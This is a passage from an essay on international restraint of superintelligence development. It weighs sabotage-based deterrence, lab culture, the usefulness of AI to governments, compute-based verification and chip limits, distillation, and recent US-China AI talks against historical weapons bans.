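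Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a different solution in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state may be unable to punish a rival that has already won, so they suggest sabotaging the rival's project before it succeeds. The attacker could begin with covert interference and move on to open cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes relations between the great powers.

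Sabotage would punish a state before it gained an advantage, but its rivals have to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals may miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary progress for one. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), also doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can wait until it has been attacked, but a state using sabotage has to strike first on uncertain evidence.

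Spies can watch advanced AI projects, as defenders can point out, because the projects need large data centers and many employees. But knowing about a project is easier than deciding to bomb it. Preventive attacks on nuclear programs have targeted countries such as Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear program in the late 1940s, even though it alone had the bomb. A threat to strike Chinese or American data centers would be less credible than the proposal requires.

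### Do the people building it want to stop?

Legro's argument about organizational culture concerns armed services, but it also applies to the companies that build the most advanced AI. These companies hire people to make models more capable, promote those who succeed and spend years preparing the data centers they need. His account therefore predicts that they will break a ban on further development or lobby against one.

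This culture appears divided. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, Axios) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models entirely. Employees also told Mills they fear that executives will put profit before safety.

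Anonymous sources cannot show how common these doubts are, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The doubts also concern two kinds of restraint. A company that refuses to release a model accepts something like a use ban, but it can still build stronger models and use them for its own research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Only those who want to stop training are asking for a development ban.

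In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) raises the obvious objection that commercial incentives will overwhelm good intentions. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Skeptics similarly argued that navies' beliefs in 1939 merely reflected what each country needed.

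The best evidence against Karpf's view would be a company that gave up a large profit for the sake of safety. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. These are weaker evidence of the same kind, because a delay costs a company much less than stopping.

### Would governments give up something so useful?

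The utility account gives the most pessimistic prediction. Armies gave up gas because they had better weapons, but governments expect AI to help with almost everything. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says American labs must keep their lead because that lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

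One reply is that a ban on superintelligence would let governments keep the AI they already have, much as the ban on blinding lasers let armies keep lasers for dazzling people and for guiding bombs. But governments would still give up the gains they expect from the next models, which investors have already paid for.

A stronger reply is that a system nobody can control is of little use to its owner. If governments came to believe this, the utility account would predict restraint. So would the ruinous version of the retaliation account, because both predictions depend on whether the builder could stay in control.

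### Can anyone check?

Advocates of a ban hope that hardware offers a way out of Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone". Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make and which use a lot of electricity. In these respects, the chips are more like enriched uranium than like the fermenters used in a germ weapons program.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. The devices could confirm that a data center was following the rules without revealing its models, on the same principle as the scanner at the Soviet missile factory. But engineers have yet to build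 or thoroughly test some of this equipment.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips.

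The low figure for chips follows from the limit on training. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²⁴ operations takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds:

| Number of H100s | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years |
| 25,000 | 1 day | 4 months |

A government could hide a thousand chips much more easily than 25,000. Agreements that rely on counting chips are therefore safer if dangerous models need about 10²⁶ operations or more.

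In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually guessed too high. In *backslashN's Shortform* the next day, the pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing, because unmonitored chips might soon be enough to build something dangerous.

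Vladimir Nesov, another commenter in the discussion, replied that Kaplan had spoken of most models, so the strongest may have used more. He argued that what matters is how much computing the dangerous abilities require, which nobody knows yet.

Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ operations is a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft, so it does not undermine the draft, but it suggests that the limit would not stay safe for long if research continued. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would fit under the limit in a little over four years. The draft would therefore also ban research into more efficient methods. That ban would be much harder to verify than the limit on operations, because research ideas are easier to hide than chips.

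Other proposals would measure something besides the size of a training run. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could presumably stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

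In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) instead propose that companies account for every hour of computing. In their example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut the share of computing it uses to improve its models from 66 to 20 percent and use more to serve customers. They admit that simple disclosure would be too easy to cheat, but think that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

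All of these methods require someone to inspect the companies from the inside. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work there with much the same access as employees, and Anthropic has unilaterally committed to this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that these evaluators check three published figures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

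An early trial shows the trade-off between transparency and security among companies. The evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that the company had cut material. This arrangement may work as long as everyone trusts the evaluator, so the United States and China would first have to find one they both trust.

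### How many could build it?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) refers to "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. The last of the six accounts predicts that this number will grow, and that a ban will fail if a single breach defeats its purpose. Superintelligence could be such a case, since punishing whoever built it would not undo the harm.

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, which would make the same performance about 170 times cheaper after two years. This is mainly evidence about how many people can use a model of a given ability. But the number of developers who can build the most advanced model may stay small if each generation needs more chips and better researchers than the last. A ban on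 developing more advanced models would remove that limit, because other developers would have time to catch up.

How fast others catch up depends partly on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. One American official called it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

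If followers keep up mainly through distillation, they will slow down when the leaders stop releasing stronger models, and an agreement among a few American companies would restrain many others. If Chinese laboratories could have made most of their progress without it, such an agreement would mostly give them time to overtake the American companies.

The best reply to the pessimistic prediction is the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which two superpowers did much to enforce. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China the same role, with the supply of chips in place of uranium. But chip production may not stay concentrated. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was many years behind. The more Washington uses chips against China, the more reason China has to build its own chip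 industry, which no agreement with American suppliers could control.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

The two governments have hardly begun to discuss such a role. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that they agreed in 2026 to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt. A social media account affiliated with Chinese state television warned that the talks might become another attempt to contain China. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026).

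They met again in Shenzhen in November. China's official account had one line on AI, which said that the two countries should cooperate to prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

Bessent went further, saying both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Even if implemented, the agreement would restrict how armies use AI, not how capable companies may make it. Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on development to the other.

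There is a little more agreement about the danger itself. Thorbecke reports that a Chinese policy framework released in September lists loss of control among the risks of AI. In one analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, only 3.6 percent came with a safety report from the developer, but leading Chinese companies have since begun to publish more. Tencent published outside evaluations of its latest model. If restraint depends on each side knowing that the other takes the risk seriously, such documents may matter more than a vague promise at a summit, though they are still far from showing that either government would stop.

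### How far does the history of weapons apply?

The verification account makes the firmest prediction, which is that a development ban without inspection will not restrain a government that wants superintelligence and thinks it can control it. This holds whether the technology proves decisive or merely very useful. The Soviet Union's secret germ weapons program is a direct precedent. The account's prediction about whether inspection could work is less firm, because that depends on untested equipment and on how much computing power a dangerous model needs.

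The retaliation account's logic is just as clear, but its prediction changes completely depending on whether the first builder would gain a permanent advantage and whether it would keep control of the AI, and both are unknown. The number of capable actors matters most if one breach is enough to defeat the restraint, which is also uncertain. The stigma and culture accounts give the least firm predictions, since a single disaster could change what the public and the companies' employees will accept.

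Most of the historical evidence concerns decisions unlike those about developing advanced AI. Of the eleven cases compared earlier, only the Soviet program tests a ban on development, and that ban failed. In most of the others, a government already had the weapon and had to decide whether to use it. A few people usually made that decision at a definite moment, and the victims would know at once if the weapon was used. By contrast, a company could approach superintelligence through a series of ordinary improvements, without anyone recognizing any of them as a breach.

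The evidence on why Churchill did not use gas, or Eisenhower the bomb, is therefore of little help in predicting whether a laboratory would cancel its next training run. Agreements on nuclear materials and missiles are closer precedents, because they restrained governments in peacetime and had to address secret cheating. But those governments knew what a bomb was and had seen what it did, whereas governments negotiating over superintelligence would have to agree on inspections while still disputing what the inspectors should look for.
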